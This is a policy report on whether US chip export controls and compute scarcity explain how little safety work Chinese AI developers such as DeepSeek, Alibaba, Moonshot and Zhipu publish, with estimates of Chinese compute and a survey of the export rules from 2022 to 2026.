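# Chip Export Controls, Scarce Compute and Safety Work at Chinese AI Developers

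## The claim, the chip rules and the kinds of safety work

The leading Chinese AI developers, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Zhipu (also known as Z.ai), publish less about safety training and testing than the leading American laboratories, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The Chinese models have gradually moved closer to the American ones in ability, according to The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs*, so a general lag in skill does not explain the difference.

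One proposed explanation, the compute-scarcity explanation, is a shortage of computing power, or compute. Since October 2022, US export controls have restricted the sale of the most advanced AI chips to Chinese companies. A company with too few chips has to choose what to run on them, and on this account it cuts safety work first. It is plausible that chips are scarce. In *Global Compute and National Security*, a report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Egan (2025) quotes DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, as saying that money had never held his company back but bans on advanced chips had. Liang was describing the company's position as a whole, so his remark isn't evidence about its safety work.

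Another possible explanation is that Chinese developers lack know-how. Researchers have published the basic methods for teaching a model to refuse harmful requests, and anyone can copy them, but other safety work is harder to learn. Testing whether a model could help someone make a pathogen requires biologists to write the questions and judge the answers, and a team that has run such tests for years knows things about drawing out a model's abilities that it never writes down. If Chinese developers lack this knowledge, more chips would change little, because they would not know what to run. But other kinds of know-how have spread fast. DeepSeek released R1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, a little more than four months after OpenAI's o1 and with about the same performance, as Egan notes. Anyone who blames missing know-how has to explain why knowledge about safety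 should spread more slowly than knowledge about capability.

The remaining explanation is weak incentives. Safety work takes money and staff time and can delay a release, and companies do more of it when a regulator, a large customer or their own employees would object if it weren't done. Chinese regulators require developers to test models before public release, mainly for politically sensitive and illegal content. Developers face much weaker pressure to find out whether a model could help with a cyberattack. The Chinese AI industry has also struggled to make profits, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by the Hindustan Times, so companies have little money for work that nobody demands. On this view, developers would use extra chips to build bigger models and serve more users.

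All three could be partly true of the same company. Distinguishing them matters because they call for different remedies: more chips or donated computing time in one case, shared methods and test sets in another, and regulation or customer pressure if incentives are to blame.

### The four links

The compute-scarcity explanation is a chain of four claims, and it fails if any one of them does.

1. Export controls reduce the compute that Chinese developers have.
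2. Developers ration the compute that remains.
3. Safety work uses enough compute, or ranks low enough among a developer's priorities, for the rationing to cut it.
4. With more compute, developers would do more safety work.

Evidence for one link in the claim does little to support the others. A company can be badly short of chips and still run every safety test it wants to, if the tests need little compute. A complaint about shortage also proves little by itself, since nearly every AI developer wants more compute than it has.

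How much compute safety work needs decides much of the argument over whether scarcity or incentives explain cuts to it. If safety work takes up a large part of a developer's compute budget, scarcity alone could force it out, even at a company that cared about it a great deal. If it takes up a tiny part and the company drops it anyway, scarcity may have prompted the cut, but the underlying cause was the low priority the company gave safety work, which is a matter of incentives.

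The last link is the hardest to observe because it concerns what would happen under different conditions. The nearest substitute for direct observation is economic reasoning about how a company would use another thousand chips.

### Compute and what developers spend it on

Egan uses "compute" for the specialised chips, data centres and infrastructure behind AI. Here it means the computing power they supply. The chips are accelerators, often called GPUs (graphics processing units) after the video-game hardware they descend from. They do very large numbers of simple multiplications and additions at once, which is most of the computation an AI model requires. Nvidia's H100 is the usual point of reference, and Huawei's Ascend series is the best-known Chinese alternative.

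Compute can be counted in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations on numbers with a fractional part. An H100 can do roughly 990 trillion of these per second at 16-bit precision, or about 3.6 × 10^18 in an hour, though real workloads reach only part of that peak. Compute can also be counted in GPU-hours. A GPU-hour is one accelerator working for one hour, so 1,000 accelerators running nonstop for 30 days deliver 720,000 GPU-hours. Because chips differ in speed, analysts often convert a mixed stock into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would give the same performance. A large training run spreads one model over thousands of accelerators that must constantly exchange results, so memory and the connections between chips can limit a run as much as arithmetic speed does.

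Developers use compute at several stages. Pre-training comes first and builds the model's basic abilities by teaching it to predict text and other data from an enormous general collection. Post-training then uses smaller, more selective data to shape how the model performs particular tasks and how it behaves. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington research institute, told VOA (2026) that limits on rented overseas computing would most affect the big pre-training runs for flagship models. Once a model is in service, answering users also takes compute, and this use, called inference, grows with the number of users. Egan adds the experiments researchers run to find better methods, most of which the public never hears about.

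All of these can draw on the same pool of chips, so running a popular chatbot can leave fewer chips for training its successor. Egan cites an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability halves about every eight months, and reproducing an advance takes fewer resources than making it first. A company with a fixed number of chips can therefore keep improving its models, but it cannot easily match a rival that has the same methods and many times the chips.

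### Four kinds of safety work

Safety training is the part of post-training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests and to behave as its developer intends. Its simplest form is safety fine-tuning. The developer collects requests the model should refuse and harmless ones that look suspicious, writes or generates a good answer to each, and trains the model further on these examples. In a common variant, people or another model compare pairs of answers, and the developer trains the model towards the preferred ones. The data set is tiny compared with the pre-training data. Much of the compute can go into generating the answers.

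Adversarial training adds a search. Before each update, an automated attacker looks for an input that makes the current model misbehave, for instance a reworded request or a small disturbance to the model's internal signals. The developer then trains the model to behave well on that input, and the search begins again. In symbols, ordinary training looks for the model parameters θ that make the average loss L(θ, x) small over inputs x, where the loss measures how far the model's output is from the desired one. Adversarial training solves

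min over θ of the average over x of [ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ) ],

where δ is any disturbance that the developer allows the attacker. If the inner search takes k steps, each about as costly as an ordinary update, the whole procedure costs about k + 1 times as much as plain fine-tuning on the same data. With ten steps the bill is some eleven times larger. Whether that makes it expensive depends on how small the starting figure was.

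A dangerous-capability evaluation measures what a model could do if it were misused or out of control. Testers ask it to break into a simulated computer network, correct a faulty laboratory protocol, or copy itself to another machine. They give it tools and time to work, and they repeat each task many times because a single failure doesn't show that the model is incapable. They often test a version without refusal training to learn what the model could do if its safeguards failed. Nearly all the compute goes to inference, and the testers' time can cost as much as the compute or more.

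Runtime monitoring checks what users type and what a deployed model answers, and blocks or flags anything that looks dangerous. Classifiers, which are small models trained to sort text into categories, do the checking, though developers sometimes use larger models. Each check uses a little compute, so the total grows with traffic for as long as the model is in service. Several Chinese developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, so anyone can download them and run the model on their own machines without a monitor. Having more chips would not let a developer monitor those copies, so a developer that publishes its weights has less reason to build a monitor.

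Content-security testing is separate from all four. A Chinese developer may put effort into it, and may use the same fine-tuning methods to train its model to refuse political questions, while doing little about weapons or hacking risks.

### The rules, 2022 to 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, issued the first broad rule on AI chips on 7 October 2022. It covered advanced chips, the equipment for making them, advanced computing products and supercomputers, according to Mondaq's *BIS Imposes New Controls To Limit The Development And Production*. The rule barred Chinese companies from buying the best accelerators and cut Chinese manufacturers off from much of the machinery for making substitutes. In a later press release, BIS said the aim was to limit China's ability to buy or make chips critical for military advantage.

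The 2022 rule limited connection speed, so Nvidia made the A800 and H800, versions of its chips with slower connections. On 17 October 2023 BIS replaced that test with one based on performance density, roughly computing power per unit of chip area, as Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) reported, and the two chips fell under the controls. The new rule took effect on 17 November 2023 and also required a licence for sales of controlled chips anywhere in the world to companies headquartered in China, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*, so that a Chinese firm could not simply order through a foreign subsidiary.

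Nvidia built the next chip, the H20, to stay under the 2023 limits. In April 2025 the Trump administration imposed a licence requirement that halted sales, and in July it reversed that decision. By then Chinese officials had begun to discourage companies from buying the chip.

A larger reversal came with the H200, a much stronger accelerator. President Trump announced on 8 December 2025 that Nvidia could ship it to "approved customers" in China, as ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* (2026) recounts. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into law on 15 January, replacing its presumption of refusal with case-by-case review. Under the conditions in the Federal Register (2026), an independent laboratory must check every shipment before it leaves the United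 States, the buyer must screen its own customers, and the applicant must list remote users in China and seven other countries. Beijing was reluctant to let the chips in and has pushed companies towards domestic hardware. This complicates the first link in the chain, because some of the shortage at Chinese developers comes from Chinese policy, and lifting American controls would not fix that part.

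The controls up to this point dealt mainly with where chips went and who bought them. They left room for remote access, in which a company rents accelerators in a data centre abroad and uses them over the network. BIS itself had advised that supplying computing capacity as a service fell outside its rules, as WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes. But in May 2025 BIS warned that training models for Chinese companies in rented data centres could be a sign of prohibited military use, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025). The same announcement shelved the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme that BIS never enforced. Chinese developers still rented on a large scale, especially in South-East Asia.

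The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closed most of this route with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence for advanced chips when the supplier knows that they will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides a "significant volume" of computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or in Country Group D:5, the countries under an American arms embargo, including China. Operators whose chips are already in place also need a licence if they later begin to serve such customers.

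The threshold is 12 million units of "aggregate total processing performance", or TPP, counted in one data centre or across several that share workloads, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). TPP is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. An H100 has a TPP of about 990 × 16, or 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 chips. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives about 750, citing the news site TechCrunch. Running without pause, 750 H100s supply 540,000 GPU-hours in 30 days. A developer could apparently still rent that much without a licence under the new control. But AnJie Broad's *BIS海外云算力限制的适用范围与边界* (2026), an analysis by a Chinese law firm, finds it unsettled whether the count applies to each customer separately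 or to all of a data centre's covered customers together. If it applies to them together, a site with several Chinese clients would reach the limit much sooner.

Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that a licence is also necessary when a third party uses the computing power to train or supply models for a covered company, so a company can't avoid the rule by using a foreign intermediary. Chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need licences whatever the size of the data centre, unless the buyer is American-owned. Commercial recommender systems, the software that picks products or videos for users, are exempt. A large Chinese internet company might therefore run its recommendations abroad and use more of its chips in China for training models.

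Data centres that already served Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence. VOA reported that BIS guidance released on 1 December set the deadline at 17 February 2027, and AnJie Broad stresses that operators must have the licence by then, not just have applied for it. BIS will decide case by case, which makes the final size of the cut hard to predict, though sources close to Zhipu and Moonshot already expect slower releases. The dates matter for testing the whole explanation because, before 19 November 2026, Chinese developers could not freely buy the best American chips but could still rent them. The remote-access rule therefore did not cause any lack of safety work on models released before that date.

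## How much compute Chinese developers have

The compute-scarcity explanation depends first on the claim that export controls reduce the compute Chinese developers have. Testing that claim requires a rough idea of how much they have now, which outsiders can only estimate. One estimate of the national total, from April 2026, ranges from 1.8 million to 4.8 million H100-equivalents. Estimates for individual companies are rougher, and for some companies the only evidence is a press report about a lease.

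Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI hardware, converts a chip into H100-equivalents by dividing the number of 8-bit operations it can perform per second on paper by the H100's figure, 1,979 trillion (*AI Chip Users Documentation*). The unit ignores memory, software and the connections between chips. Chinese companies bought about 1.5 million of Nvidia's H20 chips, according to *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an article in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy. Because the H20 is slow at arithmetic, these chips amount to only about 224,000 H100-equivalents. But the H20 reads data from memory very quickly, and ChinaTalk considers it arguably better than the H100 at serving users. Like serving users, dangerous-capability evaluations and runtime monitoring consist mostly of inference, so a count in H100-equivalents probably understates how much of this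 work Chinese developers could do.

### Counting chips

The most direct way to estimate Chinese developers' compute is to add up the chips that have reached China and those that Chinese companies can use abroad. ChinaTalk did this for four channels. Its central estimate was 2.8 million H100-equivalents, about a seventh of the 20 million that Epoch AI attributed to the leading chip designers worldwide.

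| Channel | Median (H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Chips made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Remote access to chips abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |

The figures for legal purchases are the most reliable of these numbers. The sellers, mainly Nvidia and to a lesser degree AMD, are listed companies that report their sales, and after 2022 they sold models made specially for China, so analysts don't have to guess what share of worldwide sales went there. However, ChinaTalk's list of legal purchases includes only data-centre chips. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* reports that Chinese companies also bought more than a million Nvidia gaming and workstation cards in 2026 to cover a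 shortfall in data-centre chips. These cards are useful mostly for simpler work, such as processing a user's prompt before the model begins to answer.

Smugglers leave few records, so analysts extrapolate from the cases that come to light. They typically use a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer picks a random value for each uncertain quantity from a plausible range, calculates the total, and repeats this many thousands of times. The result can be no better than the ranges the analyst chooses. CNAS (2025), the think tank for which Egan wrote, arrived at a median of 140,000 chips for 2024, with possible values from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. ChinaTalk's simulation for 2025 initially gave a median of 240,000 H100-equivalents. Then news broke of an alleged plot by executives at the server maker Supermicro to sell $2.6 billion worth of Nvidia chips to China. Adding that case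 to the model raised the median by almost a third, to 312,000.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) uses indictments and investigative reporting to identify nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents smuggled by the end of 2025. Its median estimate, which allows for undetected cases, is 660,000, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Outsiders can trace very little of this through documents. C4ADS (2026), an American non-profit that investigates illicit trade, traced restricted chips through university purchases, shipments via South-East Asia and companies with opaque ownership. According to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*, it found only 56 chips, worth $1.7 million, on the university route for July 2025 to January 2026, and $13.4 million of hardware on the South-East Asian route over several years. These figures are minimums,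 because C4ADS counted only chips that documents named explicitly. Trade statistics provide a rough check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* treats the mismatch as consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips, though customs figures can also disagree for innocent reasons.

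ChinaTalk estimated domestic production largely from company reports. Huawei accounted for about 700,000 of the 904,000 H100-equivalents, and the rest came from Alibaba's chip subsidiary T-Head, Baidu's Kunlunxin, Cambricon, Hygon and several smaller makers. The main doubt is whether these chips reach their advertised speed on real workloads, which nobody has shown independently.

Remote access is the least certain part of the count. ChinaTalk listed known overseas clusters with Chinese users, estimated a range for each, and applied a multiplier to account for undiscovered ones. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, instead starts with the capacity of American cloud companies and estimates that if Chinese customers rent a modest share of it, renting could already be raising China's compute by over 60%. The actual share is unknown. ChinaTalk asked all four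 major American cloud providers what portion of their capacity serves Chinese companies, and none would say.

ChinaTalk also doubted in April that Chinese developers could use rented chips for large training runs, because of the delay in sending data over long distances. That judgement has not held up well. A reader replied that distance was not a great obstacle to training and that Chinese limits on sending user data abroad mattered more. Jacobs reports in *Alibaba and ByteDance are moving AI training offshore* that people with direct knowledge had already told the Financial Times that Alibaba and ByteDance ran parts of their large training jobs in South-East Asia. By November ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* counted rented clusters as a third of the compute China can use to train its most advanced models.

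As a check on the total, a companion ChinaTalk article estimated how many chips China would need to train and serve the models it has, and also got about 2.8 million. The two authors did not share their numbers until both had finished, but the demand-side article acknowledges that the agreement may be luck. Any estimate from demand depends on the share of time the chips are assumed to spend doing useful work. If the true share is half that, China would need twice as many chips.

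The Chinese government put the country's AI computing capacity at 2,592 exaFLOP per second (2,592 billion billion operations) at the end of September 2026, according to 24 Chasa's *Китай ще увеличи изчислителните си мощности за ИИ до 10 000 екзафлопса* (2026), a Bulgarian newspaper report on an industry conference in Hunan. That is almost exactly the 2,576.5 that the market-research firm IDC and the server maker Inspur project for the year in Global Times' *China's intelligent computing power projected to soar 87.9% in 2026*. Gu and Cheng's *China's intelligent computing power increases over 70 percent year on year* notes that IDC measures at 16-bit precision. If the government does the same, dividing by the H100's 990 trillion operations per second gives about 2.6 million H100-equivalents. The count presumably covers only hardware inside China, so chips rented abroad would add to it. It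 also includes underused chips, since data centres in a state programme to move computing to western provinces are partly idle, according to ServerNews' *Китай рассчитывает вчетверо увеличить вычислительные мощности для ИИ к 2030 году*.

### Accounts, training reports and contracts

Counting chips gives a national figure but is little help in estimating any one company's compute. For that, analysts use disclosures by the company, its landlords and its suppliers.

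Some developers state in a technical report how many GPU-hours a training run took, as DeepSeek did for its V3 model. Dividing the GPU-hours by the length of the run gives the size of the cluster. A run of 3 million GPU-hours that lasted 60 days, for example, needed about 2,080 accelerators. This is a minimum for what the company owns or rents, because it leaves out failed runs, experiments and the chips serving users at the same time. Outsiders cannot check the reported GPU-hours.

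Company accounts are harder to manipulate. Zhipu (Z.ai) and MiniMax are listed in Hong Kong and have to publish audited accounts, so their listing documents and annual reports are the closest thing to verified figures for any of the start-ups. But the accounts report money rather than chips, so estimating GPU-hours requires assuming a price. A company that spends $200 million a year on rented accelerators at $2 per GPU-hour gets 100 million GPU-hours, equivalent to about 11,400 accelerators running all year. At $4, it gets half that. A single line for computing services may also cover training, experiments and serving paying customers, while chips bought outright appear separately, as an asset that loses value over several years.

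Price differences make comparisons with American companies' spending even less reliable. Tom's Hardware reports that in late 2026 a rack of Nvidia's B300 chips, from the generation after the H100, sold for about $600,000 internationally and $2.8 million in China. Using the international price to estimate how many chips a Chinese company bought would therefore overstate the number nearly fivefold, at least for hardware from the black market.

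The remaining evidence comes from contracts and data centres. A data centre's power supply limits how many chips it can run, and Epoch AI used OpenAI's disclosed power capacity to estimate that the company had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents. The same method gives a rough check on remote access. According to ChinaTalk, the consultancy SemiAnalysis had expected overseas leasing by the big Chinese internet companies to double by 2029, to nearly 4 gigawatts, which implies a little under 2 gigawatts now. An H100 needs something like 1.4 kilowatts, counting the server, network and cooling around it, so 1.9 gigawatts would support about 1.4 million of them. That is similar to the estimates from counting chips. It could be too high, because some of the leased space will hold ordinary servers, or too low, because newer chips do more work per watt.

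Contracts can also be a misleading measure of compute. Reuters reviewed more than 150 Chinese procurement notices, investment plans, construction contracts and company disclosures and found projects worth over $3.2 billion built around restricted Nvidia chips, according to The Standard's *Huang exit and US scrutiny imperil $3 billion in Chinese AI projects*. That total includes planned installations, buildings and power systems, not only chips already installed. It is unclear whether the processors arrived at one site in Gansu province.

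Job advertisements add some detail about which types of chip the developers use, but not how many they have. Epoch AI collected over 1,600 postings from DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, Z.ai, ByteDance and Alibaba and concluded that the companies still relied on Nvidia while exploring domestic alternatives.

### The national total and the American lead

The most widely cited recent figures come from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank that argues for tighter controls. Its October 2026 study estimated China's compute at 4.6 million H100-equivalents in 2026, rising to 8.8 million in 2027, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, which relays a South China Morning Post report. Remote access supplied about 1 million of the 2026 total. This is consistent with the IFP estimates in Hindustan Times' *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry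 hard*, which attribute nearly a quarter of supply to remote access and another fifth to smuggled chips. A fifth of 4.6 million is about 900,000, more than either ChinaTalk's or Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggling through 2025.

IFP's figure for smuggling in 2026 rests partly on assumption. According to Expansión's *Contrabando de chips genera daños de hasta 2,500 mdd* (July 2026), the think tank assumed that smugglers would take 4% of planned American chip production that year, or 276,000 chips. These appear to be B300-equivalents, each matching several H100s. David Feith of the Hudson Institute, another Washington think tank, cites IFP as putting American production at 6.89 million B300-equivalents, and 4% of that is about 276,000. An assumption of 2% or 8% would be about as easy to defend.

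ChinaTalk estimated in April that remote access made up more than a third of China's compute. In November, using a new model, it put the share at about a fifth. Its estimate of rented compute rose only slightly, from roughly 1 million H100-equivalents to 1.2 million, so the share fell because its estimate of everything else grew. If 1.2 million is a fifth, the total is about 6 million, well above IFP's figure from a month earlier. From these estimates, a reasonable range for China's compute in late 2026 is 3 to 6 million H100-equivalents, including what its companies rented abroad.

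*A big lesson of my China visit*, an article in the Understanding AI newsletter, cites an estimate that OpenAI alone has about as much compute as the entire Chinese AI industry. That is roughly right if one counts only the chips in China. Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI is 1.7 million at around the end of 2025, while ChinaTalk's figures for China add up to 1.8 million without remotely rented chips and 2.8 million with them. Both OpenAI and China have added compute since, and Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed to spend approximately $50 billion on it in 2026. The comparison makes the Chinese industry look stronger than it is in one respect, because the Chinese figure also covers universities, regional computing centres and ordinary businesses, while OpenAI's compute serves one developer.

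Estimates of the overall American lead vary more. *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), from the research organisation RAND, gave the United States roughly 10 times China's capacity, while AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* used a factor of five. IFP's latest figure is about 16, but it covers only training compute. These estimates don't necessarily conflict, because China has many older, slower chips that are no use for training the biggest models, and leaving them out makes the American lead larger.

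### Huawei and the other Chinese chipmakers

American controls would matter less every year if Chinese companies could make enough good accelerators. Their output has grown fast. Epoch AI noted in 2025 that Huawei reportedly made 200,000 Ascend 910B chips in 2024, when Nvidia legally delivered about a million chips to China. Tom's Hardware expects 1.6 million chips from Huawei in 2026, about 1 million from Alibaba and Baidu combined, and 300,000 from Cambricon. Total supply would be up to 3.5 million, including about a million made overseas, against demand of well over 5 million.

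These unit counts overstate the industry's strength because the chips are slower than Nvidia's. By ChinaTalk's conversion, an Ascend 910C is worth about three-quarters of an H100, a 910B about a third, and T-Head's chips an average of 0.15. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) made deliberately generous assumptions about Huawei, including 2 million chips in 2026, and still found that the company would produce only 4% of Nvidia's aggregate computing power that year and 2% in 2027. Epoch AI also estimates that Huawei will stay below 4% in 2026. IFP puts Chinese output at 1–2% of American production.

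The immediate limit on Chinese AI chip production is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast memory that sits beside the processor. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028 if it had only Chinese-made HBM. CXMT, the leading Chinese memory maker, has begun producing HBM3, which South Korean suppliers began shipping in 2022, but only a fifth of its output is usable, according to Hindustan Times. The processors come from SMIC, a state-backed manufacturer that cannot make the most advanced chips, largely because export controls keep it from buying the best chipmaking machines.

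The bank UBS estimates that domestic companies could supply nearly 90% of China's AI processors in 2028, up from 40% in 2025. Compute could still be scarce if that share rose mainly because foreign chips had stopped arriving. A large share of purchases also doesn't mean that developers train their best models on Chinese chips. Expansión reports that only two of the 22 notable models developed exclusively in China by 2025 were made using Chinese chips. DeepSeek may change this, since it has been training its next flagship model, V5, on Huawei's Ascend chips, according to Hindustan Times' *China's AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips*. People familiar with the work said success would show that Chinese hardware can handle training at that scale.

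### Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent

The large internet companies have money, chips and overseas data centres, but there is no reliable public count of their accelerators. Hindustan Times reports only that all three "are believed to have amassed large stockpiles" of advanced Nvidia chips, and that they are first in line for the best Chinese chips.

Alibaba's spending is the easiest to follow. It invested 126 billion yuan in the year to March 2026, up from 86 billion the year before, and most of the increase went to cloud computing and data centres, according to BOFIT (2026), the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies. Hürriyet Daily News' *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs* reports that Alibaba's capital spending from July to September 2026 was 50.5 billion yuan, or $7.6 billion. At that rate it would spend about $30 billion in a year, compared with the $50 billion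 OpenAI has committed to compute. But Alibaba's figure covers everything the company builds, and many of its chips are rented to customers such as banks and carmakers rather than used to train Qwen, its family of models. Its cloud and computing business earned nearly 61 billion yuan in the same quarter. Similarly, Epoch AI estimates that Google holds about 5 million H100-equivalents, but its *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* explains that much of this is unavailable to Google DeepMind.

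ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, probably rents more compute than any other Chinese developer, though the evidence is indirect. DayOne, which runs the two largest data-centre sites in the Malaysian state of Johor, gets 69% of its revenue from "a global technology company with a leading short-form video platform", which ChinaTalk takes to be ByteDance. Data centres with likely Chinese tenants in Johor and on the Indonesian island of Batam added about 700,000 H100-equivalents between January and October 2026. ByteDance could account for much of that, but its share of DayOne's revenue may differ from its share of the chips.

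The best evidence of what the rich companies lack comes from their applications to buy chips. ByteDance and Alibaba applied to buy 1.12 million H200s for their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, and the Bureau of Industry and Security returned every application without action, according to ChinaTalk, which cites a November 2026 disclosure by the US House of Representatives. The H200 does as many operations per second as the H100, so the order would have added nearly a quarter to IFP's total for the whole country. Companies don't usually apply for hardware on this scale unless they can pay for most of it. Export controls therefore seem to have limited these two developers' compute, since they had the money and wanted the chips, and American licensing stopped them.

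Tencent's position is less clear. Oracle reportedly agreed to lease it 100,000 chips for five years, then cancelled in early November after American officials expressed concern. Tencent had also announced a nearly threefold increase in investment, according to BOFIT.

All three also ran into Beijing's resistance to the H200. Egypt Independent, citing Reuters, reported that the Chinese government had given them and DeepSeek conditional approval to buy some. But Chinese customs officers had instructions to block the chip, and in April Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed that Nvidia had earned nothing from selling it in China, according to *Two Can Play at That Game* (Jordamøn, 2026). Nvidia has since stopped shipping it.

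### DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai and MiniMax

The start-ups have far less compute, and export controls are only part of the reason. Kyle Chan of Brookings told a congressional committee that access to capital, as well as compute, constrains the Chinese industry. China's six leading AI companies together earn about 10% of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. Hindustan Times reports that DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai are unprofitable and have to keep releasing new models to raise operating funds. If Washington lifted every restriction, these companies could still spend only a fraction of what an American laboratory does.

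DeepSeek is unusual in depending little on overseas data centres. People with knowledge of its operations told the Financial Times that it had stockpiled enough Nvidia chips before the most recent bans to train its models inside China. In 2025 the AI Futures Project estimated that DeepSeek had barely 1% of the world's advanced compute, against 5–10% for OpenAI and about 15% for Google. This was a rough estimate for a forecasting scenario, and DeepSeek's move to Huawei chips has probably made it out of date.

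Moonshot, the developer of the Kimi models, rents compute. In Lin Feng's *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models*, the consultant Paul Triolo judges that Moonshot and Alibaba rely more heavily than others on data centres abroad. Tom's Hardware reports that Moonshot has discussed renting clusters of 8,000 or more Blackwell accelerators in Europe to serve its users, but it is unclear whether the company signed a contract. ChinaTalk treats one B200, a common Blackwell chip, as about 2.5 H100s, so a cluster of 8,000 would equal about 20,000 H100s. The White House has said that Moonshot used Blackwell chips at a facility in Thailand.

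The press has reported less about Z.ai and MiniMax. Tom's Hardware reports that MiniMax leases substantial compute in China and abroad, but gives no amount. For both companies, audited spending converted to compute at an assumed rental price is still a better guide than any chip count in the news.

### Is the gap 10 times or 100 times?

Early in 2026, at the AGI-Next summit at Tsinghua University in Beijing, Lin Junyang, who then led technical work on Alibaba's Qwen models, said that the United States had 10 to 100 times as much compute as China. eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* reports that researchers there from Alibaba, Tencent and several start-ups put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the American leaders within three to five years at less than 20%.

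The lower end of Lin's range, about one order of magnitude, agrees with the outside estimates, RAND's factor of 10 and IFP's factor of 16 for training compute. The upper end, a factor of 100, is hard to reconcile with companies' total compute. A company with a hundredth of OpenAI's 1.7 million H100-equivalents would have 17,000, and one Blackwell cluster of the size Moonshot discussed would exceed that. Alibaba, which expected to fill its share of 1.12 million H200s, must have well over 17,000.

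Lin could still be right about research. As an invented example, suppose an American laboratory has ten times the compute of a Chinese one and uses half of it for training and experiments, while the Chinese company has to use 90% of its chips to serve customers. The American laboratory then has 50 times as much compute for research. This illustrates why a researcher inside Alibaba might experience a much larger gap than the difference in total compute. Safety training and testing also have to draw on the compute left after serving customers.

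### Estimates by company

| Firm | Estimate | Date | Method | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 50.5 billion yuan of capital spending in one quarter; chip count unknown | Jul–Sep 2026 | Company results (Hürriyet Daily News) | High for the money, low for Qwen's share of it |
| ByteDance | Probably the main customer of the largest Johor operator | Nov 2026 | Landlord's revenue and site tracking (ChinaTalk) | Medium for the tenancy, low for the number of chips |
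| Tencent | Lost a planned lease of 100,000 chips; stockpile of unknown size | Nov 2026 | Press reports (ChinaTalk, Hindustan Times) | Medium for the lease, low for the stockpile |
| DeepSeek | Barely 1% of the world's advanced compute | 2025 | Analysts' allocation (AI Futures Project) | Low, and old |
| Moonshot | Talks on clusters worth 20,000 or more H100-equivalents each | Nov 2026 | Press reports on leases (Tom's Hardware), converted | Low; no confirmed contract |
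| Z.ai | No chip count; audited accounts give spending | 2026 | Company accounts | High for money, low once converted to chips |
| MiniMax | Leases at home and abroad, amount unstated; audited accounts give spending | 2026 | Company accounts; press reports (Tom's Hardware) | High for money, low once converted to chips |
| OpenAI, for comparison | 1.7 million H100-equivalents | About end of 2025 | Disclosed power capacity (Epoch AI) | Medium |

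Outsiders also don't know how many of the chips work. ChinaTalk points out that Nvidia would not service clusters of smuggled hardware, and ChinaTalk's totals don't subtract chips that have burned out. A company with 50,000 accelerators might get much less computing done than that number suggests if a tenth of them are broken and slow connections hold up the rest.

The biggest unknown is how each company divides its compute among pre-training, post-training, experiments and serving users. An official at a Chinese government research centre forecast in 2026 that inference would take 85% of the country's AI computing capacity, according to 24 Chasa. A developer with 50,000 H100-equivalents that split its chips this way would have 7,500 left for everything else, or about 5.4 million GPU-hours a month at full use. None of these estimates shows how much compute goes to safety training or testing,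 and only people inside the companies would know whether that amount fell when chips became scarce.

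## What developers say and do when chips run short

Chinese AI developers have rationed computing power repeatedly since 2024. Much of this rationing was public, because customers notice when a chatbot slows down or a subscription goes off sale. Outsiders can't see internal cuts, such as shorter safety tests, unless an employee talks about them. The evidence that developers ration compute is therefore much stronger than the evidence that rationing cuts safety work.

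### Queues and slow chatbots, 2023 to 2025

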